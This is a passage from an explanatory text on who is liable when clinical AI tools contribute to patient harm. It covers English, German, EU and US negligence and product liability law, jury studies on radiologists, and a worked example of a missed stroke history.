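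When the Health Secretary announced the incident, he used the highest possible figure so that no woman would be overlooked. That motive was reasonable, but the figure included women who had moved away or died. He could have offered the extra appointments while admitting that the number and the cause were still uncertain. Screening units heard the news on the same day as the public, so they could not prepare for the calls. In a survey of 2,496 of the women, 70% thought the letter communicated well, but some who already had breast cancer found it careless to be sent the standard letter. Before writing to patients, a hospital should find out who has since become ill or died, and have a clinician contact those patients or their families personally.

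### Negligence and product liability

An injured patient can usually seek compensation from the clinician, the hospital or the manufacturer.

To win a negligence claim against a clinician, a patient must prove that the clinician owed her a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused her injury. In England, a doctor generally meets the standard if a responsible body of doctors would have acted in the same way and their practice withstands logical scrutiny. The standard can therefore change as practice does. A doctor might one day be negligent for ignoring a proven AI tool or for following one with well-known faults.

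A hospital can be liable in two ways. It normally has to pay for harm caused by the negligence of the doctors and nurses it employs, even if its managers did nothing wrong. It can also be negligent itself, for example by switching on software that nobody had tested or by giving clinicians no time to check the output. This second kind of claim matters because if a lawsuit focuses only on the last person to click "approve", she can become a "moral crumple zone", meaning that she takes the blame for a failure she had little control over.

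A product liability claim concerns the product's safety. Under strict product liability, the patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. This is a large advantage to the patient when the defect is in a model they have never seen.

### The European Union's new rules

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether the EU's 1985 directive on defective products covers software. The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, settles this by defining software as a product, whether it comes inside a device or over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The old rules continue to cover earlier products, so two patients with the same injury could have different rights if one hospital bought its software shortly before that date and the other shortly after.

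The directive also covers digital services that a product needs to work, and its examples include health monitoring that relies on a product's sensors. The server that forwards alerts from the heart patch would probably qualify. A manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by its later updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control takes on the manufacturer's liability. This could apply to a hospital that retrains a model on its own patients' data.

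If a patient makes a plausible case, the court can also order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. These rules will probably include the AI Act's requirements on design for human oversight once they apply. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a patient may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can rebut all these presumptions, but missing logs would make that much harder.

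The directive does not cover claims for a hospital's or a clinician's negligence. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume a link between someone's fault and the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. A patient who sues a hospital over its use of AI therefore still depends on national law, which differs between member states.

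### Lawsuits and jurors in the United States

Most US injury law comes from the states, and courts disagree on whether software alone is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. The case was about a teenager's suicide, not medical care, and the ruling did not decide whether anyone was liable.

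Another early ruling concerned a promise of human judgement. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, patients alleged that an insurer had used an algorithm to cut off payment for care, although its documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In February 2025 a federal court in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract continue. If an organisation advertises human review, a patient might try to enforce that promise.

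A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or argue that another party shares the fault. A 2025 Texas law requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and to tell patients about its use.

Federal law blocks some claims against manufacturers. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot use state law to challenge the safety of a device that passed the FDA's most demanding review. Most AI devices reach the market through a less demanding review, which generally gives their manufacturers much less protection.

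If a case reaches trial, a jury may have to judge a doctor who disagreed with an AI system. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) presented more than 1,300 US adults with a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When an AI system had found the brain bleed, about 73% sided with the patient, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. For the lung cancer, the figures were about 79% and 64%. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms made them more lenient toward the radiologist, at least in the brain-bleed case.

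In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults about a doctor whose choice of drug dose harmed a patient. Participants blamed doctors less for accepting AI advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. They showed no similar leniency towards doctors who rejected advice to give unusual care and gave standard care instead.

Participants in both experiments read short descriptions alone, while real jurors hear experts and deliberate together, and many claims settle before trial. The results still raise concern about how fear of lawsuits might affect review. In the British screening study described earlier, readers rightly overruled the AI about 25 times for every cancer they dismissed. If readers expect a jury to see only the missed cancer, they may stop overruling the AI, and many more healthy women would then have unnecessary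 tests. A radiologist who disagrees with the AI should record her reason at the time, and the hospital should keep the system's false-alarm rate for that period, so that a court can see both.

### A missed history of stroke

Suppose a man with atrial fibrillation visits a cardiology clinic that uses a program to calculate stroke risk. He had a stroke eight years ago, but the hospital's data feed drops any diagnosis more than five years old. The vendor's model treats a missing diagnosis as "no" and displays a low score without a warning. The cardiologist, who has six minutes for the appointment, accepts the score without asking about earlier strokes or opening the old letter that mentions one. The man leaves without a blood thinner and has a disabling stroke three months later.

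The hospital, the vendor and the cardiologist all contributed. The hospital could have found the fault by sending a few made-up patients with old diagnoses through the feed. The vendor should have expected gaps in hospital data and displayed "history incomplete". The cardiologist could have asked whether the patient had had a stroke. Her hurry explains the omission but probably doesn't excuse it in law, because a previous stroke is among the most important facts in this decision. If the hospital set the six-minute limit, that also counts against it.

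The patient also has to prove causation. If a blood thinner prevents two of every three such strokes, it would more likely than not have prevented his, which is enough in an English court. If it prevented only 40%, he would probably lose there, because English law does not normally compensate a patient for losing a chance of less than half. Courts in France and some US states could award him a share of his loss to reflect the lost chance.

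| | England | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist | Probably negligent for not asking about earlier strokes | Probably negligent; if the error was gross, she must disprove that it caused the stroke | Probably negligent, but experts would have to testify about the standard of care |
| Hospital | Pays for its employee's negligence and for its own | The same; a court may presume an error if the harm came from a risk the hospital fully controlled | Pays for its own negligence, and for hers if she is its employee or appears to act for it |
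| Vendor | Liable if negligent; strict liability for software alone is uncertain | Strictly liable if the program was defective and reached the market after 9 December 2026 | Liable if negligent; strict liability depends on whether the court treats the program as a product |

In the EU, the vendor would have to compensate the patient in full for the harm its defect helped to cause, even if the hospital's feed also contributed. It could then try to recover part of the money from the hospital.

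This arrangement matters when one party cannot pay. Suppose the loss is 900,000, with 600,000 for care and lost earnings and 300,000 for pain and suffering. A court attributes 50% of the fault to the hospital, 30% to the vendor and 20% to the cardiologist, and the vendor is bankrupt. In England or Germany, the patient can normally recover the full 900,000 from the hospital. In California, he can recover all of the 600,000 from the hospital and the cardiologist, but only their 70% share of the 300,000, for a total of 810,000.

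No court has yet applied the new directive, and it is unclear how its starting date will apply to software that changes every few weeks. The directive does not treat information as a product, so the diagnosis missing from the hospital's feed is not itself a defective product, but the program that dropped it might be. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes those who make products for their own use, although a public hospital could argue that it did not put the program into service commercially.

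Courts will also have to decide how much weight to give a hurried approval as evidence. If the log shows that the cardiologist looked at the score for four seconds, the patient's lawyer can use this against her. The cardiologist can use the same log, together with her appointment list, against the hospital. In Germany, a court presumes that a doctor did not take an essential medical step if the record doesn't mention it, so a cardiologist who asked about earlier strokes but didn't write down the answer could lose a case she deserved to win.
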